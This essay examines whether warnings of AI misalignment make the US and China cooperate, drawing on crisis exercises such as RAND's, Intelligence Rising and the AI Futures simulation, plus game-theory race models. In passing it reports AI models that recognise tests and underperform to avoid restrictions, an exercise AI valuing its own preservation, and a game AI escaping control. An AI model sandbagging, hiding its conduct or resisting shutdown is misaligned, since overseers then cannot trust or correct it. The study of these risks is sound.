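# Does evidence of AI misalignment make rival states cooperate in crisis exercises?

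## What are these exercises, and how do players learn that an AI may be misaligned?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and people often describe them as racing to build more capable systems. Many who fear where this race leads hope that if an advanced AI visibly slipped out of human control, both governments would recognise a threat to themselves and slow down together. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the need for guard rails between the two powers became especially clear when news broke, during Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to the White House, that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers.

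The hope is hard to check because no AI has yet escaped control on the scale these people have in mind, so there is no record of how rival governments respond. Crisis exercises are among the few places where people have acted out such a situation. Officials, researchers and others play presidents, cabinet members, company heads and sometimes the AI itself, and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. Their decisions on learning that an AI might be dangerous are indirect evidence of how governments would behave, but there is little other evidence.

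### The danger and the race

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers wanted. A more capable misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it was doing or resist being switched off.

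Loss of control goes further than misalignment and means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down the system. According to the same report, a misaligned AI would also need the capabilities to undermine human control and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or power grids. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think such scenarios are implausible, while others think human extinction is a possible outcome. Some exercises present an AI that is still on its developer's computers, while others begin with AI agents already loose.

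The race is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The term has no settled definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Infinite Potential*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, that some definitions require human-level performance at every intellectual task, whereas others stress how quickly the system could reach superhuman levels. The first state to build AGI might gain a large economic and military advantage, or its rival might believe it would, which is nearly as dangerous.

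It is debatable how far the United States and China are really racing to develop AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government consistently determined to win would not do. In some exercises, the designers settle the question by writing a race into the rules or the opening position.

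### Why researchers play out a crisis

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which participants take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. A facilitator presents the scenario, leads the discussion and, in some exercises, decides the outcomes of the players' actions. A run is one group playing the exercise once. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes the method as a way to practise for high-stakes situations that are hard to reproduce in a classroom, such as disasters, public health emergencies and cyberattacks.

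Strategists have long used games to study events that have never happened. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives nuclear war between states as the standard example. Researchers have no such wars to observe, so they watch how people with relevant experience make decisions in a simulated one. The players bring professional habits and a tolerance for risk that an interview might not reveal. Smith and colleagues give a related reason for gaming AGI. When nobody yet knows which factors matter in a policy problem, or how they affect one another, watching informed people argue through it can help show how the problem is structured.

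Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs of nine AGI crisis scenarios, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, and says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. War on the Rocks distinguishes games meant for teaching or exploring from "analytic" wargames, which designers build like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs to test a hypothesis. The three exercise series described below belong to the teaching and exploring group, and none was meant to measure whether a warning makes rivals cooperate.

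### Three formats

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to 16 people all play senior members of the US government. They advise the President over two hours, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The organisers write both turns of the crisis beforehand, so the second happens whatever the players chose in the first. No team plays China, so the players can only discuss what it might do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND's European arm and its partners used the same method with senior German, Dutch and French officials. Those exercises, however, open with a crisis of misuse, in which criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

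In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have developed since 2018, the rivals play in the same room. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each team chooses its actions without knowing the others' choices, and may keep some of its actions secret. Each has a budget and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and spends research effort to advance along a "technology tree", a chart showing which AI advances are prerequisites for others. The facilitator decides some outcomes, and dice rolls determine much of the rest. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

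The third format adds a player who acts as the AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, has run its four-hour exercise more than 30 times with groups of eight to 14. The exercise starts in an imagined April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the AI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and is running its own copy. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI across a table from the player acting as US President. Each half-hour round covered a few months.

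### How a warning reaches the players

A warning sign here is any evidence players receive that an AI is misaligned or that people are losing control of it. The clearest kind is a scripted briefing. RAND's players hear from an expert, ask questions and then deliberate. If they are told in the briefing that AI agents are acting on their own, they have little reason within the game to doubt it, though they may still not know what goals the agents are pursuing.

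RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins instead with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. The danger is obvious, but in this first turn players have almost no evidence of misalignment and must work out whether a hostile state, terrorists or an AI was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn from a briefing that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through the world's digital systems and have begun taking over factories.

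In the AI Futures exercise, the person playing the AI rolls dice to find out what the AI values, and the other players do not know the result. Adler drew an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity. Because the roll is hidden, it does not warn the other players, who must work out the AI's values from its conduct. They may never see evidence of misalignment, since the person playing a misaligned AI may have good reason to hide it.

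Players can run a safety test to check whether the AI is misaligned, but the test may miss the problem. Real safety tests have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models regularly recognise test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored below their usual level on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. A test that looks only for obvious misbehaviour can also pass an AI whose unwanted goals show in subtler ways. A failed test is therefore a fairly strong warning, but an eager team can easily read too much into a pass, which is only weak reassurance.

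In Intelligence Rising, the only warning may be a question from the facilitator. As teams move up the technology tree, they can put research effort into safety or neglect it. When a team is about to deploy the most advanced AI in the game, the facilitator almost always explicitly offers it the choice of waiting because of safety concerns. Each team that deploys rolls dice to determine whether its AI is safe, and one unsafe result is enough to make the ending bad. Because the roll comes after the decision to deploy, the AI is neither aligned nor misaligned when the players choose, and they must decide whether to accept the risk without any misbehaviour to look at.

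| Warning sign | How clear it is | When it comes | Whose AI is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted briefing | Clear, since the organisers vouch for it | When the script provides; in Robot Insurgency, after the damage | As the script provides; it may leave the owner unknown |
| Open attack | The danger is plain, the cause is not | Once people are already being hurt | Unknown at first, and perhaps nobody's AI |
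| Hidden roll | Invisible until the AI's conduct gives it away | Decided early, discovered late or never | At the outset, an American company's, with a stolen copy in China |
| Safety test | Ambiguous, above all when the AI passes | While the developer can still hold back | Usually the tester's own |
| Facilitator's question | Clear about the risk, silent about this particular AI | At the last moment before deployment | The deploying team's own |

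Timing matters because early signs tend to be doubtful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that control will slip gradually. If that is right, real governments would probably face something like the ambiguous test long before anything like the open attack, and the most dramatic scenarios would start late in the process.

A player's options depend on whose AI is at fault. A team whose own system looks misaligned can stop it without anyone's permission, but it may lose its lead, and explaining why it stopped reveals information. A team that suspects its rival's system can't stop it alone and has to persuade people who may think the warning is a trick. The AI Futures opening is unusual because any bad goals already in the stolen weights would be present in both countries' systems, whether or not either side knew it.

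### What players can do with a warning

Four responses matter most. Players may pause, meaning that one or both sides stop or delay developing or deploying more capable AI. They may tell the rival what the AI did or can do. They may set up joint verification, in which each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Or they may discount the evidence, treating it as a false alarm, a faulty test or a rival's ruse.

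*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single US-led effort to build AGI, includes a plan for what to do if the project halts its most advanced training because catastrophe looks imminent. The plan has three steps that can build on one another. The United States should tell China that it has paused, ideally give verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused the alarm, and begin work towards a non-proliferation treaty. The United States could take the first step alone. Sharing the evidence would mean giving up some secrecy, and the treaty would need China's consent and a way to check compliance.

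In Intelligence Rising, after the teams agree on a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply or try to break the treaty to gain an advantage. The more effort the teams have put into verification, the harder the facilitator makes it to cheat.

Discounting is the hardest of the four to observe. A player who keeps building after a warning may have dismissed it, or may have believed it but feared that the other side would not stop. Only the players' stated reasons can distinguish these cases, because the moves are the same in both, and not every account of an exercise records those reasons.

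Cooperation can also mean two different things. One is a joint emergency response: when an AI is already loose, rival governments might exchange technical details about it and disconnect infected networks at the same time. Neither side has to give up its place in the race, and the cooperation can end when the emergency does. The other is restraint in the race, where each side holds back from building the next, more capable system, perhaps for years, while trusting or checking that its rival does the same. A government might commit fully to the emergency response but refuse restraint, or even come out of the emergency wanting a stronger AI of its own for defence. Robot Insurgency mainly presents players with the emergency, while the question before deployment in Intelligence Rising is about restraint. The AI Futures exercise allows for both, so an account of "cooperation" in one of its runs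 has to specify what the two sides agreed to do.

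## When should a shared danger lead rivals to cooperate?

A government that holds back in the AI race gives up something it wants, so it needs a reason to do so. People usually point to fear. If racing risks a catastrophe that would ruin the winner along with everyone else, a state can stop out of self-interest, without any goodwill towards its rival.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can answer part of this question. A shared danger can make restraint rational, but usually only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too.

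### The case for restraint

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain the development and deployment of these systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The argument needs both claims because a state that wants mutual restraint may still refuse it if it can't check whether its rival is complying.

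*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a longer version of this argument. It concludes that the United States should not race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks, even if the assumptions of people who favour racing are correct. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But a system able to overpower any military could also overpower its maker's if it slipped out of control. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, because a slow rise would let the rival catch up or intervene, and a quick jump would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. A rival that saw the jump coming would have reason to attack the data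 centres first. Even a state that escaped all these dangers would have given a few people at home enormous power.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes AI's military benefits are large enough to race for must also believe the danger is large enough to avoid. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. A reader who expects the benefits to arrive gradually can reject the argument, but has less reason to race.

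*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that when a state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too, so the state partly creates the threat it is trying to avoid.

The standard objection is that restraint doesn't help a state whose rival carries on. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that after prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, an American Enterprise Institute commentary objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Katzke and Futerman concede that this objection can be right. They imagine a United States on the verge of superintelligence that puts the chance of losing control at 10%. It sees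 a 20% chance that China will build the system if it holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A government concerned only with its own survival would then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Holding back would be the better choice only if something reduced the chance of China building the system to below 10%.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning the race is worth 100, a joint pause is worth 60 to each side, being dominated by the winner is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both. Call the chance of catastrophe r, and suppose for now that it is the same whether one state races or both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

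If one state races while its rival pauses, the racing state wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 100 × (1 − r) − 100 × r, or 100 − 200r. The pausing state can't win but still bears the risk, so its expected payoff is −100r. If both race, each expects half the prize if there is no catastrophe and the full loss if there is, which gives 50 × (1 − r) − 100 × r, or 50 − 150r.

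| One side's expected payoff | Formula | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, and the rival pauses | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Race, and the rival pauses | 100 − 200r | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Race, and the rival races | 50 − 150r | 35 | 5 | −25 |
| Pause, and the rival races | −100r | −10 | −30 | −50 |
| Trust needed before pausing pays | (50 − 50r)/(10 + 150r) | no amount is enough | 64% | 29% |

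At r = 0.1, racing has the higher expected payoff whatever the rival does. It yields 80 rather than 60 if the rival pauses, and 35 rather than −10 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and expect 35 each, though a joint pause would have given each of them 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Defecting here means racing when the other side is counting on a pause.

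The temptation disappears when 100 − 200r falls below 60, which happens once r passes 0.2. From there on, a state that expects its rival to pause prefers to pause as well. The game has become an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect if it does not. (Katzke and Futerman call the same structure a trust dilemma. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), use its older name, the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.)

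Fear makes the joint pause a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing course alone. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium too. At r = 0.5 two racers each expect −25, while a state that stopped alone would expect −50. Its rival would still be creating the danger, so the state would lose its chance of winning and gain no safety.

Whether a state should pause or race depends on its trust, meaning the probability p it puts on the rival pausing. Pausing brings 60 with probability p and −100r otherwise. Racing brings 100 − 200r with probability p and 50 − 150r otherwise. Setting the expected payoffs equal and solving for p gives the formula in the last row of the table. At r = 0.3, a state needs to be about 64% confident that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. At r = 0.5, it needs to be only about 29% confident. Greater danger therefore helps cooperation,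 even with mutual racing still possible, because it lowers the trust each side needs.

These payoffs are invented, and the results depend on them. If both sides rate a catastrophe at −1,000 instead of −100, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of just under 4%, and at r = 0.3 a state needs only about 11% confidence that its rival will hold back. People who think of the catastrophe as human extinction will find −1,000 more realistic. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs also favor cooperation: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing against a state that holds back, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They too require only about 11% confidence, but this depends on the assumption that beating an unprepared rival is worth almost nothing, which advocates of racing deny. In the worked example, 11% confidence would be enough only if racing carried a 73% chance of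 catastrophe.

### When the two sides read the evidence differently

So far both states have agreed on r, but a warning that convinces only one of them can leave both racing. Suppose one state believes r is 0.1 and the other believes it is 0.3, perhaps because only the second has seen its own AI misbehave. The first state races, because at 0.1 racing is better for it whatever its rival does. The second would prefer a joint pause, but if it understands what its rival believes, it expects the rival to race. It then races too, because racing gives it 5 and pausing alone gives it −30. Judged by its own estimate of r, each state ends up worse off than it would under a joint pause.

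Even if both states agree about the danger, they may not cooperate if neither knows that they agree. Suppose both believe that r is 0.3, but each sees only a 60% chance that the other is convinced. An unconvinced rival would race, so neither state can be more than 60% confident that the other will pause, and each needs 64% confidence to pause itself. Both therefore race, though each wishes the other would stop. Game theorists would say they lack common knowledge, which requires each to know the danger, know that the other knows it, and so on.

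A state that shows its rival what its own AI did may raise the rival's estimate of r, and it also reveals its own estimate. But the rival has to believe the evidence, and a government that wanted to slow a competitor would have good reason to exaggerate.

### When pausing alone becomes rational

The example so far treats one racer as just as dangerous as two, which is probably too simple. Two projects give an AI two chances to escape, and competition leaves both developers less time for safety work. Let r now be the chance of catastrophe with one racer and R the higher chance with two. Against a racing rival, pausing still brings −100r, but racing now brings 50 − 150R, so pausing alone is better when R is greater than (1 + 2r)/3.

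With r at 30%, R would have to exceed about 53% for stopping to be a state's best choice regardless of what its rival does. If each project carries an independent risk of r, then R is 1 − (1 − r)², or 51%, which falls just short. R passes the threshold once r exceeds one third, because joining the race then adds more danger to the state than its chance of winning is worth. Under this assumption, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 20%, an assurance game from there to about 33%, and no dilemma above that. Trust decides the outcome only in the middle range, which is fairly narrow.

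If racing is fairly safe when one state does it but very dangerous when both do, say r = 0.1 and R = 0.5, each state wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. Game theorists call this chicken. A warning may then encourage a reckless government to keep racing, in the hope of frightening the other into stopping.

### What the formal models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, analyze a more general version in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI, and the first to do so receives A while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's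 dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is less than c.

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, which is the improvement in its odds of coming first multiplied by the gap in value between first and second place. If that gap is 100 and accelerating raises the odds from 50% to 75%, the loss from the danger must exceed 25 before restraint can hold. If accelerating raises them only to 60%, a loss above 10 is enough. Sharing the benefits of AGI more evenly, or making it harder to pull ahead, could therefore have the same effect as a more frightening warning.

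Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. In each, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries meanwhile earn returns on ordinary AI progress: C each if both keep to the baseline, F for one that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

As AGI gets closer, p falls and the bracket counts for more. This makes restraint harder if the prize outweighs the danger, because the bracket is then positive, and easier if the danger outweighs the prize, because it is then negative. A late warning should therefore work better than an early one, provided it is frightening enough to make the bracket negative. Countries that respond to each other's past conduct can do better still by threatening to accelerate permanently after a single defection. That threat works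 only if they value future returns enough and can detect the defection.

The RAND model's main weakness here is its assumption that both countries have the same information and perceive the same danger, which is doubtful when a warning is ambiguous. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the model's omissions. They also mention that accelerated development might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls it. In that case, warning signs could slow a race without an agreement between the rivals.

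A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds the prospect of destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate, including misuse and misalignment. Repeated play often helps cooperation in simpler models, including that of Abraham and colleagues, so its harmful effect here suggests that the result depends heavily on what states can do to each other between rounds.

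Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe has to be to justify a pause. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a state should match its rival's pause once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. It should pause alone only once the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. When it is less certain that superintelligence can be built, these thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed.

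By the same formulas, a state with a 95% chance of winning an even contest should pause whatever the other does, since it would probably win anyway. The state that is behind should keep racing unless a catastrophe would be nearly four times as bad as a safe win would be good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern with human participants. However, the model of Roussel and colleagues may understate what a state gives up by pausing, because a state that pauses can still win. Their moratorium is more like a slow, careful race than a halt.

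They add that people expect increasing harm from losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 US executive order and the growth of national AI safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but none of it measures how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger, and a joint pause requires both governments to be worried.

### Why knowing more about a rival can help or hurt

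The best-known early model gives a reason to hesitate before concluding that rivals should simply tell each other more. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have several teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team's score is its capability minus the safety it keeps. The highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes enmity, which is how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with disaster. At maximum enmity, a team considers the two equally bad, so the prospect of a shared catastrophe restrains it no more than the prospect of a rival's victory.

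Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that disaster becomes more likely when teams know a good deal about one another's progress. A team that knows it is just behind can see how much safety it must give up to overtake, and the leader can see how little it can keep without losing the lead. A team that doesn't know its rivals' progress has less to gain from a calculated gamble. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examine how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Abraham and colleagues count this paper among the work showing that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

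Two models from 2026 concern a different kind of knowledge, namely whether the other side has stopped. Both describe competing companies, though their designers think they may apply to the United States and China. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects the other might be a type that never stops. If both would prefer to stop together, the equilibria depend on how much each trusts that the other is not that type. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a moderate amount, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With a lot, two rational firms will almost never race forever.

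Faster detection usually helps. But if a firm can soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it may wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can prevent firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have, and only much faster monitoring restores the early stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the later model, in which firms can speed up, slow down and resume at will while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and a safer pace are both equilibria, and at high risk only the safer pace is an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for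 some time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because news that a rival is slightly ahead can lead a state to speed up, while proof that the rival has stopped can support a pause. A government that receives a warning and wants restraint should therefore care more about showing that it has halted than about showing how powerful its AI has become, though it may have to reveal some of both to explain the danger convincingly.

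Katzke and Futerman discuss the same difficulty in arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing secrets that weaken the inspected state, and treaties often fail because no inspection does both. They think a ban on superintelligence is a promising case because training would need huge data centres that a rival can spot from outside. They also think imperfect checks will be enough if both sides greatly prefer mutual restraint. They admit the prospects would worsen if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

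### How people behave when the threshold is uncertain

The closest laboratory evidence of how people actually behave, rather than how rational players should, comes from climate policy. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), put people in groups of ten and had them pay to avert a shared loss. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten of which cost 10 cents each and ten €1 each. Every contributed chip returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, everyone lost €15.

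When players know the threshold, this is an assurance game. Each player's equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6 and is well worth paying to avoid losing €15 if the other nine contribute theirs. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always averted the catastrophe. They did nearly as well when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

Cooperation collapsed when Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain, so that it might lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional expensive chip costs the player who contributes it €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player, who also gets a 5-cent return, while the group as a whole gains €2. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, because everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.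 Groups still agreed on collective goals but didn't contribute enough to meet them.

In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertain range. Groups often avoided the threshold when the range was narrow and almost always crossed it when the range was wide. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth its cost to the player who contributes it only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Science may therefore have to reduce the uncertainty a great deal before behaviour changes.

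For AI, this would mean that knowing which step would trigger a catastrophe is more useful than a vivid account of how terrible it would be. But the comparison is loose. Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that a threshold existed, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is plausible at all. In the climate game a group can make up for one selfish member, but a single careless AI developer may be enough to cause disaster. Other differences favor cooperation between states, since two governments should find it easier to reach an understanding than ten strangers, and they have far more to lose than €15. The most serious difference is that no player could gain anything by crossing the threshold, while the first state to build AGI might gain a great deal. This suggests that rival states would cooperate less readily than the laboratory groups did.

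### What the exercises can test

If the theory is right, a clear warning should influence players more than an ambiguous one, even when the ambiguous one is more alarming. A deadly cyberattack that might be the work of terrorists shouldn't produce much restraint in AI development, but a briefing that identifies a dangerous system and the step that would make it worse might. Weak warnings should often have no visible effect, because a team can learn enough to raise its estimate of r from 0.02 to 0.15 and still do better by racing, given the payoffs in the worked example.

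Evidence of misalignment should also make cooperation more likely when both sides accept it. Exercises that give the American and Chinese teams the same flawed AI make acceptance easier, since each team can examine its own copy. An exercise in which only the American players see the warning instead tests whether they expect China to believe them.

Rivals who believe in the danger are still unlikely to cooperate without a reason to trust each other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Shared warning signs would also replace the unknown threshold that thwarted cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with one that both governments recognise. In an exercise, players who can check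 on each other are likely to pause more often than players who get the same warning but have only a promise to rely on. Where checks are weak, some players will probably break the agreements they sign. Teams that are behind are likely to resist pausing the longest, unless an AI with its own bargaining power changes their incentives.

These predictions don't cover a joint emergency response, which rivals can manage even while the race itself remains a prisoner's dilemma. The theory would lose support if players raced even though they shared clear evidence and could verify a pause, or if players stopped alone when the risk was modest and they had no assurance that anyone would follow.

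## Do players delay their own AI, and do agreements to slow down hold?

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented exercise in which the United States and China both have teams and can agree to slow down. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game, facilitated 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in these runs held back its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. In the few runs that produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually tried to cheat.

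The findings come largely from the facilitators' memories. The facilitators filled in a form after 17 of the 43 runs and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of the runs. A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, had each facilitator list observations separately, then led a session to group them into themes. Most results are therefore described with words like "often" and "usually", with few counts. The claim that no team ever delayed is probably more reliable than the others, because a facilitator would likely remember an exception.

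Most runs had 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three, and the clients ranged from AI companies and insurers to university courses. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about catastrophe from AI. At least 39 of the 43 runs included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, so if these players disregarded a warning, it was seldom because the idea was new to them.

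### What a team has to do to win

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's briefing slides for new players, describes a game with four teams representing the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. Some runs use Microsoft or Baidu instead. A game lasts four to six rounds of about half an hour. In each round a team takes two actions, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or moving troops, and at least one of them must be public. It also assigns its AI researchers to projects, which it can do in secret. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to decide whether actions succeed, with a 5 or a 6 counting as success, and then narrates what follows.

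Research moves a team up a technology tree with two branches, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. The designers call the fourth and highest level radically transformative AI. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin conceived the game, defines this as AI that could bring practically irreversible change. The change would be broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and extreme enough to alter how people measure human progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare it to farming and the steam engine, and put electricity and the internal combustion engine a step below.

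The game has two versions of radically transformative AI: AGI, defined here as a single system that pursues goals, and "comprehensive AI services", a wide range of specialised systems that together can do as much. Either may turn out to be unsafe. The technology tree also includes safety technologies that make a safe outcome more likely, but researchers who work on them do not advance the team's capabilities in that round.

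A team wins if it safely develops radically transformative AI, or if its military, cyber or diplomatic strength or its budget stays three points above the next highest for a full round. Everyone loses if any team develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures, or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at seven out of ten. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it drops to two or three by the fourth round, mainly because of unaddressed harms from AI and hostile acts between the United States and China. Teams near the end of a game are therefore often short of time and in a dangerous world.

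### The choice at the point of deployment

The facilitator offered teams the chance to wait in almost every run, but no team took it. Many of these players knew about AI safety before the game, and those playing companies spent much of it telling governments how important safety was. But the companies typically assigned most of their researchers to advancing capabilities. As they neared the top of the technology tree, they hurried to develop the safety technologies they still lacked while already preparing to deploy.

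The rules partly explain this. Suppose a team values a win at 1, an ending in which nobody wins at 0, and a catastrophe at −L. If its AI has a probability q of being safe, deploying is worth q − (1 − q)L, which is better than waiting when q is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a team that considers a catastrophe as bad as a win is good, and 80% for a team that considers it four times as bad.

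Now suppose a rival is also about to deploy, and the team considers a rival victory worse than nobody winning by an amount d. The game allows both teams to win if both deploy safely. The threshold then falls to (L − d)/(1 + L), regardless of how likely the rival's AI is to be safe. If L is 4 and d is 2, the team should deploy if it thinks its own AI is more than 40% likely to be safe, which is half the threshold without a rival. A player who sees a catastrophe as merely losing a game, so that L is 0, should always deploy. Real leaders would presumably set L far higher than players do, although they would also fear a rival's victory more.

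These thresholds assume that the team knows q, but it can only guess. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early and much looser version of the game that ends in 2035 with reports that somebody has built AGI. Sources in the story put the chance that it is safe between 25% and 75%. Within that range, a player with L at 1 could justify either choice, and an ambitious team will be tempted to believe the higher figure.

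More than one team often reaches radically transformative AI in the final round, and a single unsafe system is enough to make the game end badly. Each team may meet a safety standard it thinks is reasonable and still leave a high combined risk. If three teams each deploy a system that is 80% likely to be safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three are safe is about 51%.

Players in a later session kept racing despite a warning much blunter than a question about waiting. In the Paris game that Gruetzemacher moderated and TIME described in 2025, human-level AI was within reach and no team had assigned any resources to safety research that round. Gruetzemacher told all the teams that a catastrophe was now a matter of time, and that they might have a chance if they found a way to collaborate. The teams doubted each other's intentions and kept racing until one deployed a model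 without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

In Paris, every team heard the warning at the same moment and knew that the others had heard it. As the assurance game would predict, a shared warning was not enough without a reason to expect restraint from the other side. This was one session, however, and TIME notes that the designers' belief in imminent and dangerous AI is built into the rules. The moderator's warning was also general. No particular AI had been caught misbehaving, and players might respond differently if one had.

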